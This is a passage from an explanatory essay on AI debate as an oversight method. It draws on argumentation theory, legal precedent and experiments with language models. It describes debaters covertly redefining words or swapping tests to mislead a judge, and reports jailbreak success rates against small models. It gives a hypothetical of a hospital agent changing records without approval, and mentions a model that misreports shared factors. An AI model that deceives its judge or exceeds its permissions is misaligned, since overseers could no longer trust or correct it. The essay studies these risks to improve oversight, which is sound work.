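The store is less helpful if Paul keeps the word but changes its meaning. He might say that by "safe" he meant safe for someone who drives slowly. His store would contain the same word, "safe", before and after this reply. The change would show only if the store also had a separate entry for what Paul meant by "safe", made before Olga mentioned the top speed.

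Someone must also keep the record. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had language models keep it during live debates. A model in this role has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a debater who quietly redefines a word is relying on the model to miss the change.

### What a retraction should cost

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, describes a speaker who agrees that a witness is trustworthy. When the other speaker concludes that they must accept what the witness says, the first replies that perhaps the witness is not trustworthy after all. Nobody can build an argument against an opponent who keeps doing this.

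But a discussion can settle a disagreement only if the person who made the claim withdraws it or the person who doubted it stops doubting. Krabbe adds that someone who never retracts anything, even when faced with good arguments, is not a reasonable person to argue with. Some retractions should be compulsory. In one of Hamblin's systems, a speaker who is committed to both a statement and its negation must withdraw one when the other speaker demands it.

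Krabbe, summarising and extending a 1995 book he wrote with Douglas Walton, would allow most retractions but make them "just a bit costly". In one example, Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold, because John says the almanac predicts it. Olga asks what good the almanac is. Peter admits it may not be much good and points to the weather reports instead. Olga then asks whether John can be trusted. Her question no longer matters, because Peter needed John only for the argument from the almanac.

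Under Krabbe's rule, when Peter retracts his trust in the almanac, he also loses the other reasons he combined with it in the same argument, and any reasons he gave for it. He can keep the forecast, which now rests on the weather reports. If he retracts the forecast itself, he has lost.

A retraction must also be complete. In Walton and Krabbe's system, speakers may not withdraw a statement while keeping others that together imply it. Suppose a debater accepts that the script deletes records without a phone number, and that some appointments have no phone number. To withdraw an admission that some appointments will be lost, the debater must also withdraw one of those two statements.

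Krabbe also distinguishes assertions from concessions. Speakers must defend an assertion if someone challenges it, whereas a concession only lets the other side use the statement. If Olga agrees for the sake of argument that the almanac is right, Peter can't then demand that she prove it. A debate protocol that ignored this difference would discourage debaters from conceding minor points, so the judge would have more disputes to read.

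A debate's rules can be stricter in some parts than in others. Walton and Krabbe describe a discussion in which speakers can usually revise their views, except during short, rigorous exchanges about a single point. The prime-counting game needs the stricter rules of those exchanges.

### Deciding what is in dispute, and who must prove it

Another way to prevent moved goalposts is to establish what the parties disagree about before they argue. In the 1990s Thomas Gordon built a program called the Pleadings Game, which models the pretrial stage of a civil case. Each party must respond to every relevant open claim the other has made. Any claim that a party concedes is added to a background theory that both accept. Prakken explains that the game ends with a list of the claims still in dispute, which go to the court. If no claims are left, the plaintiff wins when the main claim follows from what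 the parties have agreed, and otherwise the defendant wins.

The hospital's debaters could use a stage like this to agree that "safe" means no appointments are lost. If they can't agree, the judge at least learns that the word is in dispute.

Most of these systems have only two participants, and neither can force the other to admit defeat. Prakken's *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (2008) adds a court and divides the dispute into two phases. In the argumentation phase, the parties argue, and the court can exclude evidence and decide who has the burden of production, which is the duty to support a disputed statement. In the decision phase, the court weighs the arguments and then applies the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses on an issue if the evidence is balanced.

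In Prakken's example, a plaintiff says the defendant owes him 500 euros under a contract. The defendant denies signing it. The court rules that the person relying on the signature must prove it genuine, and the plaintiff produces three matching signatures. The defendant also claims to have been insane at the time, and offers what looks like an official court document declaring this. Because the document looks official, the court makes the plaintiff prove that it is not. He has a laboratory report saying it is a forgery, but he submits the report too late, so the court excludes it.

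The plaintiff then argues that he could not have known the defendant was insane because the defendant looked normal. The court accepts that the signature is genuine but rejects the claim because the plaintiff might have learned of the insanity by checking the court's register.

The parties in this model can't reopen a ruling on the burden of production. In an AI debate, a judge could rule that whoever calls a plan safe must define "safe", and the debaters could not keep arguing about who should define it. But the judge knows less than the debaters and may put the burden on the wrong one. If nobody can reopen a mistaken ruling, it could decide the debate, so a protocol might do better to let debaters appeal.

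Many formal systems require each move to reply to a particular earlier one, which can also hinder good questioning. Prakken points out that lawyers don't question witnesses this way. Suppose a witness says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, and finally whether all students are away then. If the prosecutor had to say at the start which statement the questions were meant to attack, the witness could prepare for them. Cross-examination in AI debate also depends on hiding the purpose of a question, which is a good reason to keep cross-examination separate from the main exchange.

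### Testing a rule with imaginary cases

Lawyers revise their claims openly when they argue before the United States Supreme Court. Ashley, Lynch and colleagues, in *A Process Model of Legal Argument with Hypotheticals*, set out the usual pattern. A lawyer proposes a test, meaning a general rule for deciding the case. The court describes an imaginary case in which the test seems to give the wrong result. The lawyer then has three options:

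- **Keep the test.** If the court has suggested that the test is too broad, the lawyer argues that the imaginary case resembles the real one and should have the same result.
- **Modify the test.** The lawyer distinguishes the imaginary case from the real one and adds a condition, or narrows a definition, so that the test no longer covers the imaginary case.
- **Abandon the test.** The lawyer proposes a different one.

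If the court uses an imaginary case to suggest that the test is too narrow, the lawyer can keep the test by distinguishing that case from the real one, or accept that the two are alike and broaden the test.

Ashley and colleagues take their examples from *California v. Carney*, which concerned whether police needed a warrant to search a parked motor home. California's lawyer proposed that police need no warrant to search anything that has wheels and can move under its own power. The court asked about a motor home that had been parked in a mobile home park for three months, connected to water and electricity. The lawyer kept the test and argued that police can't know how long a vehicle has been there.

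He later broadened the test from wheels to signs that a vehicle can move. The court then asked about a tent that a camper had pitched beside the motor home and could move just as quickly. He kept the new test, arguing that the police can more easily tell whether a vehicle can move than whether somebody lives in a tent.

Carney's lawyer proposed that police need a warrant to search a place that has the signs of a home. The court imagined a large Cadillac with a bed inside and curtains drawn around it. The lawyer narrowed the test to vehicles with features of a home that a reasonable observer could see. The court then asked about a van driving down the road, and the lawyer added an exception for vehicles "imminently capable of motion".

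Everyone in the courtroom could hear these changes and ask how they affected the argument. Under Ashley and colleagues' model, a modified test must still give the lawyer the result he wants in the real case, much as a court that distinguishes a precedent must leave the earlier result standing. Carney's lawyer may have failed this requirement with his last change. Carney's motor home was parked, but it had an engine and could presumably have driven away within minutes, so the new exception would have covered it.

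Ashley and colleagues built a program called LARGO that helps law students draw diagrams of such arguments. It prompts them to consider whether the lawyer changed the test in response to the imaginary case. Features of the students' diagrams correlated with their scores on a standardised reasoning test and with how long they had been at law school. This suggests that following changes to the lawyer's test is part of legal argument skill, though it doesn't show that the program would help a judge notice a hidden change.

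Bench-Capon (2023), in *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?*, reports that researchers in AI and law have done little with imaginary cases since 2010. He explains that these cases mostly probe how to decide which factors apply to a case (factor ascription), whereas most later programs start with the factors already in place. Researchers have also concentrated on courts' published opinions, which usually state the final test and leave out the ones that the lawyers tried and dropped. A debate judge who looks only at each side's closing statement would likewise miss the tests that side had abandoned.

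### Three ways to change a claim

Suppose the first debater in the hospital case says that the hospital should approve the move if the script is safe, and agrees that "safe" means no appointments are lost. The second debater points out that the script deletes any record without a phone number. The first debater could reply in any of these ways.

| Change | Reply | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
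| Announced narrowing | "I was wrong about those records. The script is safe for records that have a phone number." | A list of every version of the claim, with the objection that led to each change |
| Swapped test | "The move will finish before the clinic opens, so the hospital should approve it." | A commitment store that includes the test each debater has accepted |
| Redefined term | "The script is safe, because no outsider can read the records." | A definition written down before the objection, or cross-examination of copies saved before it |

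The announced narrowing is legitimate, but the judge still has to check what the narrower claim supports. The debater can still argue for approval if every appointment has a phone number. But if 200 appointments don't have one, the debater has admitted that the plan will lose those appointments, and must offer a new plan or a new argument. The list of versions makes the change easy to see because it puts the old claim beside the new one.

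Swapping tests may also be legitimate if the debater admits it. Lawyers can abandon a test and propose another, and finishing before the clinic opens may be a good reason to approve the move. In this reply, however, the debater presents the new test as if it had been the question all along. The commitment store would show that the debater accepted a test about lost records and never withdrew it. The judge could then ask the debater to meet that test or openly abandon it.

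A redefined term is the hardest of the three to catch, since the debater keeps defending the same sentence. The commitment store will expose the change only if someone recorded what the word meant, and nobody can define every word in advance. Cross-examination helps because the second debater can wait to see which word causes trouble and then ask the earlier copies what it meant. It works less well if the debater planned the ambiguity from the start, because the copies may all plan to give the same vague answer. The second debater would then have to show the judge that the answer was too vague to support the claim.

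Forbidding debaters to change anything they have said could avoid all this, but it would punish honest mistakes. Suppose the first debater says that the billing job moved 40,000 records, then finds in the log that it moved 30,000. Under a ban, the debater must either defend a false number or lose. Training on that reward would teach models to stand by their errors and to avoid exact figures, since a debater who says only that the job was "large" has nothing to correct. Henselmans and colleagues avoided a similar design mistake when they kept their rating of commitment stability out of their quality scores.

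Letting debaters retract freely would create the opposite problem. A dishonest debater could make twenty claims, withdraw the ones the opponent refuted, and win on the claims the opponent had no time to check.

Krabbe's rule suits AI debate better than either extreme. The judge doesn't need to know whether a debater is correcting an honest mistake or abandoning a lie, because the retraction has the same effect on the argument in both cases. The debater who corrects the size of the billing job can still argue for the move. But if the appointments job has 35,000 records, the debater can no longer claim it is no bigger than the job that worked.

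## Which oversight questions have precedents

In the hospital debate, the billing job is a past event that engineers observed but nobody ruled on. It gives the judge some evidence about what the script will do to the appointments, but it can't bind the judge the way a higher court's decision binds a lower court. A case base for AI oversight could easily contain both observed events and rulings, and the tests for forced decisions would apply to both in the same way.

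Courts distinguish questions of law from questions of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most court cases create no precedent, because the parties agree on the law and disagree only about who did what. If a court finds that one driver ran a red light, that finding doesn't bind a later court deciding whether another driver did. A precedent comes from a dispute about the law, and it binds later courts because the earlier court had the power to settle that dispute.

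When a past decision serves only as evidence, how much people should trust it depends on who made it, who argued the case, and what evidence and time they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* mention appeal courts, whose members may be more experienced, pool their views and have longer to think. The judge in an AI debate could ask similar questions about a past answer, such as whether a capable opponent argued against it and whether anyone later checked it.

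### Did the agent exceed its instructions?

Suppose a hospital has told an AI agent not to make "significant changes" to patient records without approval. Last month the agent replaced a patient's phone number without asking. It logged the change and staff could undo it, but nurses rely on that number. The hospital's records manager ruled that the agent had exceeded its instructions. The ruling is a precedent with one factor against the agent (staff rely on the entry) and two in its favour (the agent logged the change, and staff could undo it).

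This month the agent changes an allergy entry without asking. It logs the change, but nobody can undo it. Staff rely on this entry too, and the agent has no new excuse, so under the result model the manager must rule against the agent again. If a nurse had asked for the change, that would be a distinction, because it would be a reason to think that the instruction allowed this change although it did not allow the earlier one.

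A forced answer here is more than consistent with earlier rulings, because the hospital wrote the instruction and its manager has the authority to interpret it. "Significant" had no exact meaning before the first ruling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when the law leaves an issue open, a court can decide it either way without error, and the decision then changes the law. The manager's ruling likewise settled part of what "significant" means, and engineers can rely on it when they plan. The judge of an earlier debate could not settle the meaning unless the hospital had delegated that power. Otherwise, the judge's ruling is only a prediction of what the hospital would say.

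The precedent also can't show whether the agent changed the allergy entry in the first place. For that, the hospital needs the log.

### Is this request harmful?

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, argue that a flat rule against helping with cyberattacks is too crude. In their example, an instructor wants students to practise by attacking a simple website that they host themselves, and asks a language model for help. A precedent would be an earlier request together with the decision to help or refuse. If the model once helped another class attack a practice site, it should help this one too, unless the new request can be distinguished from the earlier one. For example, the new code might work just as well against real websites, which would remove part of the reason for calling the earlier request harmless.

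The value of a forced answer depends on what "harmful" means. If it means "against the company's policy", the company can settle borderline requests by deciding them, as the hospital did. If it means "likely to hurt someone", an earlier decision may be wrong, and following it repeats the harm. Most safety categories combine the company's choice of how much risk of misuse to accept with a factual question, such as how easily a stranger could use the code to attack a bank.

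### Is this proof or diagnosis correct?

Mathematicians reuse old theorems because the theorems are true, regardless of who approved them. Resembling an accepted proof does not make a new proof valid. Suppose a debater cites an accepted proof with the same structure to defend a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for the number 1 and then shows that if the claim holds for any number, it also holds for the next. If the new proof never establishes the claim for 1, it fails, whether or not the older proof exists. Past proofs can show a judge where errors tend to occur, but the judge must still check the step itself or run the proof through a program that checks every step.

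Past cases matter more in medicine, where a doctor often can't check a diagnosis directly. The best precedent would be a patient whose diagnosis surgeons later confirmed. Suppose one such patient had appendicitis, with a fever, pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count. A new patient has the same three signs, and nothing in the record counts against appendicitis. The result model would require the same diagnosis, but the new patient may have a kidney infection, because different diseases can produce the same recorded signs.

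A distinction would be a finding, such as blood in the urine, that points to another possible explanation. But a doctor who can't name a distinction might still be right to diagnose a kidney infection. The forced answer therefore means only that the doctor has treated two similar records differently and should think about why. One precedent can force a decision in law, but one patient is very little evidence, so it would help more to know how many patients with these signs had appendicitis.

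An accusation that an agent made a harmful change without permission raises all three kinds of question. The debaters would have to separate what the agent did, whether the change was harmful and what the instructions allowed before they could sensibly cite precedents.

### Guiding AI systems with decided cases

Researchers have proposed using decided cases mainly for questions about norms and borderline categories. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) described how to build a collection of questions people might ask an AI system, along with public judgments about suitable answers. They worked through the method for legal advice, starting with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts affected whether an AI should refuse, answer in general terms, give specific advice or ask for more information.

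One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts thought it mattered whether children played the games and whether advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote versions of the question in which the advertisers collected nothing, kept what they collected, or shared it with the company. Members of the public would rate possible answers to each version for appropriateness and harm.

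The variations resemble HYPO's hypotheticals, but the ratings record what people want an AI to say, and a popular answer can be legally wrong.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a related method in an experiment with 95 people. A person or a language model marks each of 15 similar past cases as a precedent or as not applicable, and the chosen precedents determine the decision. Chen and Zhang compared this with giving the decision-maker written rules. In three Reddit communities, the task was to keep or remove comments, and in two groups of social media users, it was to rate how toxic posts were.

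Precedents did significantly better than rules in four of the five groups. Accuracy rose by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for language models. The exception was the Reddit community AmItheAsshole. Chen and Zhang suspect that lenient moderation there made the choice of method matter less.

The participants also gave their own final decision after reading the cases. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. The gain appeared only when the precedents people had chosen also dictated the result. (In AmItheAsshole it was the other way round, and people did better when they were free to depart from the precedents.)

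In this experiment, a decision was accurate if it matched the group's own recorded judgment. Past decisions therefore had authority over the answer, so the results don't carry over to questions of fact. Chen and Zhang also didn't measure whether similar cases received the same decision. Participants could drop an inconvenient precedent without explaining how it differed from the case at hand, whereas in a debate the opponent could demand that explanation.

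Jin and colleagues later used cases to train two small open models. They trained one version of each model with detailed safety rules and another with a short rule and illustrative cases. They then tested the models with a program that repeatedly rewords a harmful request to get the model to comply. It succeeded on 38.0% of requests against Llama 3 8B trained with detailed rules and 30.5% against the version trained with cases. For Deepthought-8B, the figures were 79.9% and 78.6%. A further method that added reinforcement learning lowered the success rate to 20.4% for Llama and 76.2% for Deepthought, and both models also refused slightly fewer safe requests than before training. These results favour cases, but the versions trained with cases also had much shorter rules, so we can't tell which change helped.

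*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2026, first written in 2024) compares decided cases with written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a list of principles. The public can read and debate such a list, but the model has to work out what a word like "fair" means from its training data. Cases show how people apply the word, but they don't by themselves show which similarities matter. Feng and colleagues asked experts to choose the relevant similarities, and Caputo objects that this excludes everyone else's view.

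Caputo, who now works with the researchers behind both case-based projects, proposes combining the two approaches. People would choose principles, and a language model would write borderline cases for each. People would decide whether the principle applied and explain why, and a model could reason from their decisions. People could accept a decision without agreeing on the principle behind it, as in Sunstein's defence of analogy. The proposal is untested. It is plausible for norms and categories, where people's agreement can help make an answer right, but agreement has no bearing on whether a proof is valid.

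### Do precedents change decisions?

Experiments with real judges suggest that precedents influence them less than lawyers expect. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges a simulated appeal and varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, but the rate at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

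A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021), 299 judges from seven countries spent up to 55 minutes deciding an international criminal appeal and setting a prison sentence. The precedent's effect was barely detectable. Spamann estimates that it was smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant or of a sentence length mentioned in the materials. But the precedent came from a court of equal rank, and one from a higher court might have had more influence.

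Language models may respond differently. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the federal judge experiment using GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best, in place of the judges. They found that precedent strongly affected its decisions. None of these three experiments tested whether precedents led to similar decisions in similar cases. A model that follows precedent closely should be more consistent, but it will also follow bad precedents.

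### When the earlier decision was wrong

A guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water in a rental runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work, but not minor inconveniences. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put this request to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which approved it three times out of six. They then added three past cases with weaker claims, including one in which the guests had left the hot tap running for an hour. The model never approved the new request when the record showed that the company had denied all three, but approved it every time when they changed the record to show three approvals.

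In 65 close cases, changing the recorded outcomes from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. A warning that the records might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded outcomes. Yao and colleagues detected no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

DeepSeek's answer about the hot water makes some sense, because if the company really had paid guests who emptied the tank themselves, the result model would require it to pay this guest, who has a better claim. Under that model, one wrong approval requires approving every stronger claim, and one wrong denial requires denying every weaker claim. DeepSeek's decisions fit this pattern. Its approval rate was highest, at 76.7%, when the records showed approvals of weak claims, and lowest, at 6.4%, when they showed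 denials of strong ones.

Accurate records can also mislead. Yao and colleagues had a search program retrieve similar cases with their correct outcomes. On 39 requests that people had also judged, Opus 5.5 agreed with the human answer 20 points less often with these cases than with no past cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol 15 points less often. Hiding the outcomes doesn't solve the problem. When the models saw only the facts of past cases, approval rates in all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points lower after strong past claims than after weak ones. A guest who had ten minutes of hot water may seem to have little to complain about next to one who had no water.

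Courts have several ways to limit the damage from a bad decision. The losing party can appeal to a higher court. A court with the power to do so can overrule an old precedent, but only if it thinks the decision was wrong, and often only if it finds the decision "clearly" or "plainly" wrong. Legislatures can also overturn a court's decision by passing a law. Caputo notes that when the US Congress does this, it shows the courts that they extended earlier cases in the wrong direction. Courts also publish their reasons, which helps later readers find the faulty step.

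Some of these remedies would need changes for AI debate. A high bar for overruling makes sense when people have planned around a rule, but nobody is entitled to have a factual error repeated, so better evidence should be enough to overrule a precedent that contains one. Overruling normally changes the law for past events as well as future ones, so whoever maintained a debate's case base would need to record which precedents each decision relied on and recheck those decisions when a precedent was overruled.

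Appeals work only if the loser notices the mistake, and two debaters that are copies of the same model may both miss it because they share a false belief. Published reasons can be incomplete, as they were in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, but other people can still check whether those reasons support the result.

### What courts keep from the jury

Courts also try to prevent mistakes by controlling what the people deciding the facts may hear. In an American jury trial, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides what happened. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the jury may generally hear anything that makes a fact in dispute more or less probable, with many exceptions. Rule 403 allows the judge to exclude relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will mislead, confuse or unfairly prejudice the jury, or waste time. Another rule generally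 excludes evidence of a person's past wrongs when its only use is to suggest that the person acted the same way again.

Developers could train debaters to avoid certain arguments, or have a screener remove them before the judge reads the debate. In the hospital case, the screener might cut a twentieth trivial difference between the two jobs, or a frightening story about lost records at a hospital that used different software. The rule about past wrongs would suit this case poorly, because two runs of the same script have far more in common than two acts by the same person, which makes the billing job useful evidence.

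Evidence law is an imperfect guide, because lawmakers may have been mistaken about what misleads juries and because some rules serve purposes other than finding the truth. A client's conversations with a lawyer, for example, usually stay private even if they would reveal the truth. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because wrongly punishing someone is worse than wrongly letting someone go. A debate about an irreversible plan might deliberately favour caution in the same way.

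Screening is hardest when the danger comes from a poor analogy. To remove the comparison with the billing job as misleading, a screener would already have to know that the missing backup matters, and the judge needs the debate to find that out. A more capable AI model might be able to screen out such comparisons, but then someone would have to supervise that model too.

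## Whether language models can apply these structures

A model that screens comparisons, or argues about them, has to tell which differences between two cases matter. CATO's method makes this easy to test, because once somebody has written each case as a list of factors and fixed the hierarchy above them, a short program can compute the single right answer to every question about distinctions.

### Finding the distinctions that matter

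Zhang and colleagues, whose formal definitions of distinctions and significance appeared earlier, used such a program to mark the answers of six language models from 2025. Another program generated pairs of fictional cases, giving four of CATO's factors to the precedent and four to the current case. It built the pairs to include particular difficulties, such as a blocked factor or a chance to downplay a distinction. The models received both lists of factors, the definitions and a worked example. For the harder tasks, they also received CATO's hierarchy as a text diagram.

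Each model attempted three tasks, with 253 problems in each. It had to list all the distinctions between two cases, judge whether a party could emphasise or downplay a given distinction, and find every significant distinction.

| Model | Listing all distinctions | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
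| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-reasoning version | 100% | 30.04% | 0% |

None of the models made the mistake that Desai and Ashley saw in law students, who cited differences that helped the other side. But each factor came labelled with the side it favoured, so the models only had to compare two lists.

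The low scores in the last column are partly due to the marking, which gave a model credit for a problem only if its list of significant distinctions was exactly right. GPT-5 was right about a single distinction 92% of the time. If it were equally reliable on every distinction in a problem, it would get all four right about 72% of the time, or all eight, the most that two four-factor cases can have, about 52% of the time. It scored only 23%, so an accumulation of separate errors doesn't explain its score. Separate errors do nearly explain the score of the reasoning version of Qwen3, which got 34% when the same calculation for four distinctions gives 38%. This is only a rough check, because the generator tailored its problems to each task.

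gpt-oss-120b made one such error in its written reasoning. In the problem discussed earlier, where invasive techniques (F22) could replace identical products (F18), the model missed the link from F22 to improper means and called F18 significant. The program marked this answer wrong, although F18 would be significant under CATO's stricter rule.

Most of the models also reasoned longer when they got the answer wrong. When judging one distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (words or pieces of words) on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones, though Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more on right answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models fall into unproductive loops. A simpler explanation is that hard problems take longer and produce more mistakes. Reasoning clearly helped overall, since the version of Qwen3 without reasoning never found the right set of significant distinctions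 in any of the 253 problems.

Much stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do. The scores also matter less because a program already gets every one of these answers right, and a model that can run code could use that program instead of tracing the hierarchy itself.

### Writing the three-step argument

A debater also has to turn the comparison into an argument. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write both sides of HYPO's three-step exchange. Each problem contained a current case and two precedents, with about 12 factors per case. GPT-4.1 then listed the factors each argument attributed to each case, so that a program could compare them with the factors in the problem.

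A factor counted as invented if the model attached it to a case that lacked it, even if another case in the problem had it. The score for avoiding this was

1 − (invented factors ÷ supplied factors).

Scores ranged from 90.3% to 99.6% in the two tests where an argument was available, each with 30 problems. GPT-4o did best, though one of its arguments included the error that the defendant in a precedent knew the information was confidential, which was true only of the current case.

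Omissions were much more common. In the standard test, GPT-4o mentioned 85.2% of the supplied factors and GPT-4o-mini only 42.5%. In one exchange, Llama 3 8B argued for a plaintiff whose former employee had taken development materials to the defendant (F7). The precedent it cited, which a plaintiff had won, also had this factor, but the model did not mention the shared factor.

Omissions are the more worrying fault for AI debate, since the hospital's judge made a mistake over a fact that neither debater mentioned. But this measure probably exaggerates them, because it counts every factor in all three cases, and a good argument can leave some out. Most of the models also had to fit the whole exchange into 500 tokens, or a few hundred words.

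Zhang and colleagues then set 30 problems in which the current case shared no factor with either precedent. HYPO does not allow anyone to cite such precedents, and the instructions told the models to say so and stop. GPT-4o stopped in 86.7% of the problems, QwQ-32B in 56.7% and Llama 4 Maverick in 50%. The other five models stopped in fewer than a quarter, and three of those five models never stopped. A DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if it found no common factors, and then claimed that the cases shared two.

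When the models failed to stop, they mostly cited real facts. For example, GPT-4o's argument correctly cited the defendant's use of deception and invasive techniques, but neither precedent involved them. A judge who checked only whether the facts were true would have found nothing wrong.

The rule behind this test is questionable, however. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the current plaintiff has two strengths and no weaknesses, while the plaintiff in the precedent won with two weaknesses and no strengths. The two cases share no factor, so HYPO would not let anyone cite the precedent. But under the result model, the precedent requires a decision for the current plaintiff, because the current plaintiff's case is stronger in every respect. Such lopsided cases must be rare, but a language model that cited this precedent would be making a good argument.

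### Adding a model that checks

Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, tried to reduce these faults by dividing the work among three copies of a model. The first writes each step of the argument. The second, the factor analyst, checks each step against the supplied lists, reports any invented factors and can stop the writer. The third suggests improvements to the wording and the use of facts, and the writer may revise once.

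Zhang and Ashley tested four models with about five factors per case. In 90 problems, the cases shared no factors. In another 90, the outcomes were reversed, so the precedent meant for the plaintiff was one the defendant had won. The correct response to both kinds was to stop. Zhang and Ashley compared the checking arrangement with three others: a single model, a single model with more careful instructions, and two copies arguing opposite sides without a checker. The table shows how often the models stopped with a checker, beside the highest figure from the other three arrangements.

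| Model | Outcomes reversed: best without a checker | Outcomes reversed: with a checker | No shared factors: best without a checker | No shared factors: with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.9% | 73.3% | 0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.1% | 92.2% | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.9% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 92.2% | 0% | 42.2% |

The checker also raised GPT-4o-mini's score for avoiding invented factors when the cases had nothing in common, from 78.1% as a single model to 91.7%. When an argument was available, the checker raised the share of supplied factors the model used from 76.6% to 88.6%.

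Having an opponent made almost no difference to how often the models stopped. When two copies argued opposite sides without a checker, they stopped in at most 6.7% of the problems of either kind. This was not a test of AI debate, since nobody had trained the copies to win by exposing each other's errors, but it suggests that assigning a model to the other side isn't enough to make it reliably object to a baseless analogy.

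These figures depend heavily on the set-up. When the cases shared no factors, a single GPT-4o never stopped in this test, but it stopped in 86.7% of such problems in the earlier test, which used different instructions and longer lists. The right response to the problems with reversed outcomes is also debatable. In the earlier test, it was to swap the precedents and argue, as a competent lawyer would.

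A second language model is also an odd choice for checking whether two lists share a factor, since one line of code can do that and would have stopped every time. Zhang and Ashley's checker is more useful for catching arguments that attribute a factor to the wrong case, because that requires understanding ordinary language.

### Deciding which factors a case has

All these experiments gave the models the factors, but in a real dispute somebody must first decide which factors apply, a step called factor ascription. Suppose the hospital has a three-week-old copy of its appointment records. The main distinction between the appointments job and the billing job disappears if that copy counts as a backup, but stands if it doesn't count because it lacks every appointment made since. Comparing the jobs is trivial either way, so the whole dispute is about whether the copy counts as a backup.

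The evidence on how well models do this is more limited. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) tested three small open models on short passages about trade secrets. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, whether a passage contained a given factor. They scored each classifier by how reliably it ranked passages with the factor above passages without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For all 26 of CATO's factors, the best score in each model was at least 0.998.

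A classifier that only counted words and pairs of words did almost as well as the language models, so this result is not strong evidence that the models recognise legal factors. Language models had written the passages, each two to four sentences long and usually about one factor, so the wording alone was enough to identify the factor. A harder test would change the facts while keeping the words. Zhang and Ashley suggest a passage in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures, which would not count as F6.

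They also looked for single features inside the models that tracked each factor. In the smallest model, the same feature best tracked two factors, F16 (anyone could learn the information by taking the product apart) and F25 (the defendant did so). That difference would matter a great deal to a court. The overlap doesn't prove that the model confuses the two factors, but researchers can start with this feature when a model's summary of a case mixes them up.

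*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) tries to do without a hand-coded case base. It leaves past cases as ordinary prose and lists only the new case's factors. In its example, a bank decides on credit card applications, with ten possible factors. A language model decides whether each past case is relevant, meaning that it contains no factor that the new case lacks. For each relevant case, the model picks out which of the new case's factors are present, and a program then does the reasoning.

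The program starts from a default answer, such as rejection, and lets a more detailed relevant case override a less detailed one with the opposite outcome. Suppose the bank once rejected someone with a limited credit history. It later approved someone with a limited credit history, too little income, and a long, stable job. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval isn't relevant because this applicant has no stable job, so the program follows the rejection.

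Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested this on 50 sets of ten past cases, comparing it with giving a model all the cases in a single prompt and asking for an outcome. They counted an answer as right if it matched the outcome the program would produce from perfect factor lists. The results below are for GPT-4o with a default of rejection.

| Factors in the new application | Model reads the cases, program decides | Model does everything |
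|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | 54% |
| 8 | 74% | 46% |
| 10 | 98% | 18% |

The results may have more to do with the models' errors in reading the cases than with the number of factors, although the paper concludes that the program becomes more important as that number grows. The models tended to label irrelevant past cases as relevant. When the new application has six of the ten factors, only about one past case in 16 is relevant, so the program often relied on irrelevant ones. When the application has all ten, every past case is relevant and this bias does no harm. Even with relevant cases, the models identified the right factors only about 80% of the time, and a program that reasons perfectly from the wrong factors can do worse than a model that guesses.

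Review by a second model can improve the translation from prose into a formal structure. In *CAF-Gen* (2026), one model translates written arguments into the format of Carneades, a formal framework for argument, and another reviews the result. The review raised the acceptance rate from 34.6% to 91.3%. But two models with no stake in the outcome may accept a reading that one of the parties would contest. In the hospital example, both debaters would have to accept that an old copy is a backup before anyone could treat the point as settled.

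### Writing critical questions

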